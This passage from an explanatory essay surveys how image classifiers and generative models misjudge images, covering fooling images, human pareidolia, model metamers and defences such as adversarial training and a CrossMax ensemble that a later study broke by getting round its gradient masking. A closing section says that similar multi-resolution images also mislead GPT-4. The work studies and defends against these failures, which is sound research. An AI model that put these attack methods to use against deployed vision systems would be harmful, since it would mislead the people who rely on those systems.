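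The result depended on how much noise was left at that point. The method produced blank images when a lot of noise was left, cartoon-like drawings when a moderate amount was left, and blurry photographs when little was left. The training data contained no cartoons. For a model trained on small photographs of objects and animals, the researchers compared these images with 512 ordinary samples at several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher density.

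They also blurred photographs of faces by different amounts. Blurring always raised the density the model assigned, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 pictures, density had a correlation of 0.97 with how little information a picture contained, measured by the size of its compressed file. They had blurred six sevenths of those pictures, so the correlation may be weaker among ordinary photographs.

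Coin tosses give a simple version of the same effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Its probability is still only about 10⁻²²², so nobody will ever see it. Nearly every real sequence has around 600 heads. A blank image is like the run of heads. Real faces have pores, stray hairs and uneven light. Any exact arrangement of these details is improbable, but nearly every photograph of a face has some arrangement of them.

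Other researchers had already found that density is a poor guide to whether an image belongs with the training data. Karczewski and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Nalisnick and others that generative models can assign higher densities to unfamiliar kinds of data than to their training data. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the difference between typical samples and the most probable ones. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* goes further by examining the images with unusually high density, but its practical method finds the exact peak only when the data follow a bell curve, so it could have missed still denser images.

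### The average face and an ordinary one

The centre of StyleGAN's input space gives the least strange answer. An input of zero produces an ordinary-looking face. StyleGAN first converts *z* into the internal code *w*, so the average of many such codes, *w̄*, gives a second possible centre. Users often move codes towards that average to get more conventional pictures:

new w = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0 every picture becomes the average face. According to earlier studies cited by Grissom and colleagues, this face is a white woman's.

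Among the labelled photographs, the discriminator gave its highest scores to short-haired white men, so the average face is not the one it scores highest. The most face-like image can therefore differ between a generator and a discriminator, even when they are trained together on the same faces.

It is also somewhat lucky that the centre looks so normal. The generator almost never receives an input near zero during training, so it isn't directly trained to produce a good face there. Its output apparently changes smoothly enough with the input that the point in the middle of many faces also produces a face. A generator whose output changed more abruptly might produce something odd at the centre and still produce excellent faces from typical inputs.

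A typical sample is simply a face that could belong to anyone. GANs trained on faces can draw samples that people often can't distinguish from photographs. To get a face from a diffusion model trained on all kinds of pictures, a program can follow two gradients together:

gradient of log p(x | face) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log p(face | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term, which keeps the picture similar to the training images, and a classifier supplies the second, which steers the picture towards the label. An ordinary classifier can be useful here, even though maximizing its score alone would often produce noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that replacing it with a robust classifier improved the pictures further.

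## Do people make the same mistakes?

When researchers call a network's answer wrong, or an image unnatural, they nearly always mean that people would see something else. If people also saw a robin in coloured static, it would be odd to call "robin" an error. Psychologists have tested how people respond to several kinds of image that networks get wrong, and the results vary a lot from one kind to another.

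### A face for a quarter of a second

Someone who sees a face in a wall socket still knows that it is a socket. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* (Wardle, Taubert and colleagues, 2020), 20 people rated from 0 to 10 how easily they could see a face in each of 96 photographs. Real faces averaged 9.96, objects with an illusory face 6.27, and similar objects without one 0.70.

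The researchers then showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to 22 people while recording their brains' magnetic fields, which track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the recordings which of the three kinds of picture a person was seeing, and tested it on pictures not used in training. It could distinguish all three kinds by 130 milliseconds after a picture appeared. At about 160 milliseconds, the brain's response to real faces was more similar to its response to illusory faces than to its response to the matched objects. By about 260 milliseconds, the brain was responding to illusory faces much as it did to ordinary objects.

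Pareidolia has two rival explanations. People may look at an ambiguous object and gradually interpret its marks as features, or the brain may have a fast face detector with loose criteria that sometimes responds to objects that aren't faces. The timing favours the fast detector, because the signal that separated illusory faces from objects peaked as early as the one for real faces. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* also supports this explanation, since people can't inspect an object closely in peripheral vision.

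A loose early test followed by a stricter one resembles the Viola-Jones cascade, but people still see the face in the socket long after 260 milliseconds. Wardle and colleagues call this curious and suggest that their recordings capture the early processing that leads to the illusion.

It is less clear whether other animals have the illusion. Taubert and colleagues reported in 2017 that macaques tend to look towards illusory faces, and Wardle and colleagues take such behaviour as a sign that pareidolia is common to primates. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* offers another explanation: macaques also like to look at small round parts of objects, and illusory faces have more of these. In that study's recordings from eight monkeys, face cells responded to illusory faces mainly because of the object's parts, not their face-like arrangement. *The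 neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* notes that children have the illusion by age three to five and describes the evidence from other species as mixed, with more recent work suggesting that only humans have it.

### Searching for a neuron's favourite picture

Researchers can run a version of activation maximisation on a living brain cell, even without a gradient. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) evaluates a method that combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm, much like the search that produced Nguyen's fooling images. A macaque views the generated pictures while an electrode records from its visual cortex, and the program makes the next batch from the generator inputs whose pictures drew the strongest responses.

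The choice of generator matters here, as it did for artificial networks. The generator in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the internal activity of an image network, but it can also produce combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures that don't resemble any particular object. A search that uses it can therefore end with a picture that contains no face, even when the neuron responds strongly to faces.

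Other recordings suggest that this could easily happen. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports that a single feature, often the eyes or the mouth, dominated the responses of most neurons in two face areas, and that combinations of parts added very little. A search for images that make such a neuron fire more might need to produce only something eye-like, much as BagNet's scoring rule would give a sheet of eyes a higher score than a portrait. Neurons elsewhere can be even harder to match to a single category. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

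But a single neuron corresponds to one unit inside a network, not to the network's final label, and what someone reports seeing depends on a great many neurons. If one face neuron responded most strongly to an odd picture, that would show that brains also contain parts that respond this way, but not that the monkey, or anyone else, took the picture for a face.

### Can people guess the network's label?

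Nguyen and colleagues noticed that someone who knows a fooling image's label can often find traces of the object in it, even though such images are supposed to mean nothing to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, using eight experiments with about 200 people each, or 400 in the last. In most of them, participants were told that a machine had given each picture a label, sometimes a surprising one, and had to guess which label it chose. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a fairly reliable guide to a network's errors.

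Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The table shows both measures. "People above chance", Zhou and Firestone's measure, is the share of participants who matched the network more often than chance. "Average agreement" is the share of images on which a typical participant matched the network.

| Images | Choice offered | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
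|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Pattern fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Pattern fooling images | 48 labels, guess the network's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Pattern fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static fooling images | Match one of eight images to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
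| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in a corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered textures | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, guessing produces one match on average, so a person who matched the network on just two images counted as above chance. Half of those with exactly one match also counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would meet this standard. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the images.

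The agreement was also very uneven. People agreed with the network on an image it labelled "chainlink fence", which looks like a chain-link fence, but on 21 of the 48 images agreement was at or below chance. This helps explain why the network's label ranked ninth on average even though it was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. The most telling one tested how the answer options affected agreement with the network. People saw ten of the pattern images and chose from four labels for each. When the three alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then picked alternatives that shared an obvious visual feature with the image. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" came with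 "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, although the network had been over 99% confident in its labels with those same alternatives available.

The 28.5% figure is no more a natural rate of agreement than 74.2% is, because the researchers chose these alternatives to tempt people. But the network had the same alternatives available and did not choose them. People apparently used the colour or the curve to rule out unlikely answers, whereas the network picked out one label in a thousand.

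Agreement also depended on the image. Nguyen's search had produced several images for each label, and a separate group of people picked the most and least convincing of five. Agreement was well above chance for the most convincing images and below it for the least convincing, although the network was equally confident in both. People were at chance on static images of digits and on new static images that Dujmović and colleagues made with gradient steps to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18.

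Finally, the researchers chose 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks in the same way. People again picked the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, and slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were tempting. An image can therefore fool many networks in the same way without containing anything that leads people to the same label.

Average agreement is the better measure of whether people share these errors, and it shows that they mostly don't. But Zhou and Firestone rightly point out that a network has to pick some label, while people distinguish between looking *like* a thing and appearing to *be* that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. They suggest that a network might make the same distinction about its "bagels" if its list of labels allowed it.

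### Perturbations that work on people

People seem largely immune to the faint perturbations that fool ordinary networks. Dujmović and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds and their accuracy dropped by less than 10%. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) also report an influence on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

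Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects by using robust classifiers to design the changes. They measured the size of a perturbation as its length:

size = √(sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 pixel values)

Each value runs from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the researchers concentrated on perturbations of up to 30. Random changes of that size don't affect what people see. Spread evenly, a perturbation of size 30 moves each value by about 0.08, or 20 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. That is roughly twenty times the one-step change that was enough to fool the simple linear score in the earlier calculation, so these perturbations aren't as faint.

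The experiment recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people then chose among nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), none of which was for human faces. With perturbations of size 30, made using a robust classifier to destroy the original category, about 90% of answers no longer matched that category. Perturbations of the same size made using a standard network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect wasn't just due to people having too little time to look.

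Perturbations made using the robust classifier could also steer people towards a chosen category. At size 30, people picked the intended animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same size limit, had no measurable effect. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people picked the intended category 55% of the time. Perturbations still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second robust network.

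The rate was highest, 70%, when the search began from pure noise, although for some animals the resulting images often weren't convincing. People had to choose from a closed list of nine animals, just as a classifier has to choose from a closed list of labels, so a crab-like smudge was presumably enough for them to choose "crab".

Gaziv and colleagues describe their finding as "wormholes" from one human perception to another, and they treat the changed answers as errors because the photograph originally showed something else. That label is debatable, because if a perturbation adds a turtle's features to a photograph of a dog and most people then see a turtle, "turtle" may be a reasonable answer. The experiment shows that a fairly small perturbation in the right direction can change what people see, and that a robust classifier can find that direction.

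### Images that a network can't tell apart

Another test uses pairs of images that differ in ways a network ignores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues recorded a network's activity at one layer while it processed a photograph. They then used gradients to adjust a noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. The activity in every later layer matches as well, so the network gives both images the same label.

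The result is called a model metamer, after the colour-vision term for physically different mixtures of light that look identical. People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got deeper, and for the last layers of standard networks they did little better than chance. Many of these images looked like noise.

A metamer is in one way a worse failure than a fooling image, because neither extreme activity in the chosen layer nor softmax can explain the error. The metamer puts that layer into almost the same state as a real photograph of, say, a dog does, whereas a search that only raises a score may drive the network into a state that no photograph would produce.

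The mismatch persisted in networks trained without labels. It also persisted in networks trained on images with painted-over textures, so a preference for texture can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial training made the metamers clearly easier for people to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size didn't. After adversarial training, people still struggled with metamers from the late layers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, not statistically significant).

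Other networks often failed to recognize the metamers that people couldn't recognize. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores its own set of differences, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. Despite a slight tension, this is compatible with fooling images transferring between networks. A search for a high score may find patterns that many networks share, while matching one network's inner activity also exploits that network's peculiarities.

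### Generated faces that pass as real

People do make one error that resembles a network scoring a synthetic image above a genuine one. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues showed 124 people photographs of real White faces and White faces generated by StyleGAN2, and asked which were human. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but 51.1% of the real ones. The researchers had found the same pattern in older data from Nightingale and Farid, where the rates were 69.5% and 52.2%. For non-White faces in those data, both rates were close to 50%.

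StyleGAN2 was trained on photographs in which about 69% of the faces were White. Miller and colleagues suspected that this made its White faces especially close to average. They asked 610 other people to rate the faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that any were artificial. These raters found the generated faces more average, more familiar, better proportioned and less memorable. Participants in the first experiment had taken familiar, well-proportioned and forgettable faces to be human, when those qualities were more typical of the generated faces. A program given only the 14 average ratings distinguished the real faces from the generated ones with 94% accuracy, so people could perceive the relevant differences but misread them.

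Confidence was a poor guide here too. People who made more mistakes about the generated faces were more confident in their judgements of them.

The effect depends on the faces. The test set excluded generated images with visible flaws. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* lists several studies in which people found GAN faces more realistic than real ones, but *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found that people judged real faces to be real more often than generated ones. That study used a diffusion model and a racially mixed set of faces, and people also rated its real faces as less distinctive. Because both the generator and the mix of faces changed, it is hard to say which made the difference.

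The picture showed a face, and these people were wrong about where it came from, which is a different mistake from seeing a face where there is none.

### Which errors belong to networks alone?

People and some networks both find faces where there are none (pareidolia), but people are much more prone to it than a detector trained on human faces, which detected only about 1% of the illusory faces. People can also recognise the labelled object in some pattern fooling images, and perturbations made using robust classifiers change what people see as well as how networks label the image.

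People don't seem to label static confidently, as networks do, or to be fooled by the faint perturbations that fool standard networks. Zhou and Firestone raise a possible exception for faint perturbations, which people may miss merely because their eyes can't resolve them. That would tell us little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues answer that networks also fail on changes anyone can see, such as an unusual colour or pose. I can't rebut that reply for visible changes, but it doesn't settle the question for the faintest ones.

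The evidence about networks and people is also unequal in a way that is hard to fix. Researchers can compute a network's gradient exactly and search for its worst errors for as long as they like. They can't do that with a person, so Gaziv and colleagues searched with a robust network as a stand-in, and they describe their rates as lower bounds. People may make stranger errors than anyone has found, but the best search so far has produced pictures with visible animal features, not static that people confidently identify as a robin.

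## Can a network be trained to reject these images?

People shown television static can say that it is static. Researchers have tried to give networks the same option, so that they don't confidently label static as something else. They have put even more work into making networks resist adversarial perturbations, so that a network still labels a photograph of a dog "dog" after someone has altered it slightly. Training for one aim may do little for the other, because a slightly altered photograph is very close to a real one, while static is far from all real photographs.

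### Adding a label for nonsense

The most direct remedy is to add a label for images that fit none of the existing ones. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by breeding pattern images to fool a digit network, adding 6,000 of them to the training set under an eleventh label, "fooling images", and training a new network. Then they bred images to fool the new network, added 1,000 of those, and trained again.

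The researchers continued until they had fifteen networks. By then about a quarter of the training images had the eleventh label, and the search still found unrecognisable images that the fifteenth network labelled as digits with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network but rose to 97.6% for the fifth. Adding the eleventh label hardly changed accuracy on real digits, but it didn't give lasting protection against unrecognisable images.

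The same remedy seemed to work on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images under a 1,001st label, about seven times as many images as a typical label has, and retrained the network once. The median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. With fewer fooling images, retraining didn't help.

The retrained ImageNet network had learned less than the drop suggests. Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on PicBreeder with the same encoding, and it labelled 45 of them as fooling images. It had apparently learned to spot the style of the encoding, which is easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. The researchers used that same encoding to attack the retrained network, so the 11.7% is little evidence of how it would do against static or images made by following the gradient.

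Face detectors can already report that an image contains no face, but McCoyd and Wagner still fooled one by searching for images it would label as faces. Training a network on examples of nonsense images helps it reject similar ones, but a search can still look for images unlike those examples.

### Lowering confidence on unfamiliar images

Another approach keeps the list of labels unchanged but rejects any image whose confidence score falls below a threshold, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes. This works only if the network gives lower scores to images that fit none of the labels.

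An ordinary network often fails to reject images unlike those it was trained on. Hein and colleagues took a network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of its test photographs. That threshold also accepted 78% of pictures of house numbers, 82% of blurred noise images, and all of the noise images that a search had adjusted to raise the network's confidence.

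The researchers therefore changed the training. In the simpler of their two methods, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the network is penalised for assigning them any label with high confidence. They made these images by shuffling the pixels of training photographs or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result. With ten labels, the penalty is lowest when the network gives each label 10%.

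The stronger method borrows from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to raise its error. Before each update, a search looks near every noise image for the version that makes the network most confident, and the penalty applies to that version. The quantity to minimise is

(average error on photographs) + λ · (average over noise images z of the highest log-confidence within 0.3 of z)

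where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and λ, which the researchers set to 1, weighs the second part against the first. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks in their top label.

| Images shown | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
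| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after search | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Perturbed test photographs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on plain noise taught the network to recognise plain noise, but a search could still push its confidence to 98.5%. Including the search in the training clearly worked as a way to reject this type of nonsense. It cut that confidence to 11.2%, even though the test search took 200 steps and the training search only 40. Accuracy on the ordinary task didn't suffer.

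The benefits of training on noise didn't extend to photographs of unfamiliar things. The network was just as confident about classrooms as before, though none of its ten categories is a classroom. If faces behave like other categories, training on noise wouldn't stop a network from labeling a wall socket as a face.

The protection is also limited for nonsense images. Every gradient search in these tests stayed within 0.3 of its starting image, but a search for fooling images has no such restriction. When Hein and colleagues instead scaled up random noise and clipped it to valid pixel values, the house-number network trained with the stronger method still gave more than 95% confidence to half of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network did so for 3.4%.

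Radial basis function networks, which made no errors on noise in Goodfellow and colleagues' test, have low confidence far from their training data without any special training. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks give all labels nearly equal probability there, because every logit shrinks towards zero. Hein and colleagues call finding a class of neural networks with the same guarantee a very important open problem.

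### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training is the best-tested defence against perturbations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated its aim as a contest between the network's weights and an attacker:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and (*x*, *y*) is an image with its correct label, drawn from the kind of data the network is meant for. The attacker adds a change δ from the permitted set *S* to the image. *L* is the error of a network with weights θ on the changed image, measured against the correct label *y*. The inner maximum is the largest error the attacker can cause on one image, and training searches for weights that make the average of these largest errors as small as possible.

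On CIFAR-10, *S* usually allows each pixel value to move by at most 8 steps out of 255. To approximate the worst change, the attacker starts from a random point within that limit and repeats

new x = the nearest permitted image to [ x + α · sign(gradient of L at x) ]

With a step size α of 2, the program moves a pixel value that was 100 in the original photograph up or down by 2 at each step, keeping it between 92 and 108. After about ten of these steps, the program trains the network on the altered image with the *original* label. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), altering the images this way makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

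If the error is small for every permitted change, no permitted attack can succeed. But the bad change that the loop finds may not be the worst one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the loop from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final errors were very similar, which suggests that much worse changes are at least hard to find by following gradients.

Their networks were far more resistant to attack than earlier ones. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack within the limit. Under their strongest attacks, it was over 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker had no access to the network and had to use images made with another, it rose to over 95% and 64%.

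Adversarial training can't be expected to remove fooling images. Its formula averages over labelled images and includes only changes in *S*, so static never enters the calculation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the chance that random noise lands within 8 steps of a given photograph on every one is below one in 10³⁶⁰⁰. Adversarial training may still change how a network treats static, because the same weights process every image, but its objective doesn't measure that change.

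### How much further can adversarial training go?

By 2023 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had reached 71.07%, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024, with 93.68% on unaltered images. They trained a large network on hundreds of millions of computer-generated pictures in the style of the collection. To see what more computing power would buy, they also trained networks of many sizes on data sets of different size and quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect training images, one of these reduces to

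L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and *A*, *B*, *E* and the exponents are constants estimated from the experiments. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the error approaches *E*. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an error of *E* corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

They put human performance at about 90% too, and calculated that training a network to match it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. 25,000 of the best chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do that many. The estimate assumes 2024 training methods, and better ones could reduce it.

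Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had defeated the record network. The 90% figure for people counts the other 7,371 images as correct, which implies that the three labelled about 64% of the difficult ones correctly. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the attack had removed or replaced what the label described. These invalid images help explain why people would get only 90%, since in 39% of them most of the people made the same mistake as the network. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations made with robust classifiers also change what people see.

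Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the estimated human figure 96.5%. Three judges from the research team are a weak basis for a human standard, and nobody had searched for images that would fool those judges. Still, the study shows that a perfect score on this test would be undesirable, because a network would have to label some pictures "horse" that no longer show a horse.

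### Checking how probable the image is

Nguyen and colleagues suggested a different remedy in 2014, a generative model of images and labels together. Unlike an ordinary classifier, this model would give the probability *p*(*x*) of the image itself, so a program could discount the label whenever *p*(*x*) is low.

In the earlier example with two bell curves, the program would correctly reject the picture at *x* = 10, no matter how high the classifier's confidence was. In 2014 no generative model could handle photographs as varied as ImageNet's, and the researchers did not test the idea.

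Generative models have since become very good at producing pictures, but *p*(*x*) has turned out to be an unreliable test of familiarity. The simplest images have the highest density, so a lower limit on density would reject static but accept a blank picture. Partly for this reason, Hein and colleagues changed the classifier's training instead.

An upper limit would also reject the blank picture, since real photographs rarely have such a high density. A more basic difficulty is that a trained network computes the density, so an attacker can search for an image that passes both the density test and the classifier. The search might find a proper face, as hoped, or it might find an image whose density the network gets wrong.

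### Combining resolutions and layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to make a network resist adversarial perturbations without adversarial training, partly by imitating how human eyes jitter over a scene. They make four copies of an image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, add noise and small random shifts to each, and enlarge them to the same size. The network classifies the stack of copies as one input, so a perturbation has to work at several resolutions at once.

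The defence also uses the network's inner layers. When the researchers perturbed an image of a dog so that the last layer classified it as a car, small classifiers attached to the middle layers mostly still classified it as a dog. Similarly, an attack on a middle layer didn't carry over to the early or late ones. Combining the layers' predictions should therefore make an attack harder, provided that a large error in one layer can't override the rest.

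A plain average doesn't prevent that. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" logits of (4, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 50), and an attack caused the last pair. The averages are 2.3 for cat and 16.7 for dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, giving (0, −4), (0, −3) and (−50, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each label, which is 0 for both labels here. Finally, it takes the middle value for each label, 0 for cat and −3 for dog, so "cat" wins. To combine many layers of one network, the researchers take the third-highest value instead of the middle one.

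They tested the defence with AutoAttack, the set of attacks behind the public leaderboard RobustBench, in a version meant for networks that use randomness. Three such networks combined reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. With some adversarial training added, the figures were 78% and 51%, above the leaderboard's best. The CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 test images, so their margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

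AutoAttack was too weak to test this defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and got similar scores, 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They found that the defence's randomness and CrossMax made the gradient unreliable for finding nearby inputs that the network misclassifies, a problem known as gradient masking. An attack that follows such a gradient fails even when a successful perturbation exists.

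One test of the attack code used a network altered so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version within the range the attack was allowed to search. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

Their own attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found perturbations for that easier network, and applied them to the full defence. This alone cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws reduced it to 28%, and using more steps and a different error measure reduced it to 11%. The final figure on CIFAR-100 was 14%. These figures correct an earlier version of the evaluation, which exaggerated the damage because of a bug, found by Fort, that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large.

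Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, but a fall from 62% to 11% is too large to be sampling error. They didn't test the versions with adversarial training, which hadn't been released, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the 78% claim. There is reason to doubt it, since stronger attacks have broken nearly all defences of this sort. Besides adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues list two approaches that have held up. One computes a provable lower limit on a network's robustness, and the other, randomised smoothing, combines the network's answers for many noisy copies of an image. Both also concern small changes to an image.

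Against this defence, an unlimited search for "cat" that started from a blank image produced a picture with cat-like features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model whose adversarial images look meaningful to people will also be robust. Their own defence is a counterexample, because its adversarial images looked meaningful but it had little resistance to small changes. The meaningful images also don't show that the network rejects nonsense, because a search along a masked gradient could miss nonsense images that score just as well, much as AutoAttack missed the perturbations.

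### Do robust networks still accept nonsense?

Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that networks were still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work. They also started from random noise and searched for images that networks would label with 90% confidence. These images give the clearest evidence of how a network's resistance to small changes relates to its handling of nonsense images.

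In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, every image shown from this search looked like noise. At 60%, the images for two of the ten labels, dog and horse, were recognisable, and at 71% the deer was too. Resistance to small changes evidently helps with nonsense images, but slowly. Robust networks also typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs that they label correctly. The noise-like images got higher confidence than these photographs, so a confidence threshold would reject the photographs first.

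The search stops as soon as the score passes 90%, which favours images that still resemble the noise it started from. Santurkar and colleagues started closer to real photographs and showed that robust classifiers can also guide a search to recognisable pictures. But a network that reliably rejected nonsense wouldn't give the noise-like images a score of 90%.

Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network learned to give searched noise about 11% confidence, but it still averaged 63% on perturbed photographs. Its confidence was about as good as chance at separating perturbed photographs from untouched ones.

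The evidence for vision-language models is more limited. For a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", Salvatore and colleagues report that CLIP gives white noise a score of about 0.25, not far below the usual 0.3 for real photographs. This leaves little room for a threshold between the two, even before anyone searches for a misleading image. Longer, more specific captions widen the gap by lowering the score for noise to about 0.17.

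GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the 2,629 images that had fooled Bartoldson's network, compared with about 64% for the three people, although the attack had not targeted GPT-4. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also built images from layers at several resolutions to mislead large vision-language models, and Zhang and colleagues, who had broken the defence, say the same idea produced attacks that also work on GPT-4. Newer models may label these images more accurately, but a fair test would need to search for new images that fool each model.

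## Are these failures unknown unknowns?

The defences that rejected nonsense images worked best on the kinds used in training, so it matters whether engineers can foresee which images a network will get wrong. People often call errors that nobody foresaw "unknown unknowns", a phrase Donald Rumsfeld made famous as US defence secretary. Machine-learning researchers use the phrase more narrowly, and whether these failures count as unknown unknowns depends on which sense is used.

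### Unknown to the model or to its builders?

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, sort a model's errors by its confidence. Low-confidence errors are known unknowns, because the low confidence is a warning, while high-confidence errors are unknown unknowns.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the same definition and gives the example of a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may learn nothing else and then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

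*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) uses "unknown unknowns" for aspects of the world that a system's model leaves out. Dietterich's group trained a classifier to sort stream insects into 54 groups. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the classifier was bound to mislabel all of them because it had only 54 labels. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) connects the two uses of the term by treating unmodelled aspects of the world as one cause of confident errors.

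None of these definitions depends on what the model's builders expected. Lakkaraju and colleagues left the white dogs out of the training set on purpose, so the errors can't have surprised them. If an error only has to be confident to qualify, every fooling image is an unknown unknown by definition, and the term isn't very informative. A stricter definition, closer to everyday use, also requires that the builders did not anticipate the error.

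### Paying people to find confident errors

*Beat the Machine* begins with a company that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of pages of each kind. The classifier then misses one hateful page in 20, so a person checking random pages would read about 20,000 to find one miss. Checking only the pages where the classifier is unsure saves work but overlooks the errors it makes with confidence.

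The researchers instead paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Their first design worked badly because people sometimes waited hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, which were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

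The final design separated the search for missed hate speech from the search for false alarms. People earned 1 cent for the basic task and a bonus of up to 50 cents for finding an error by the classifier. The bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, so people earned most for unknown unknowns. Other people checked what each page actually contained.

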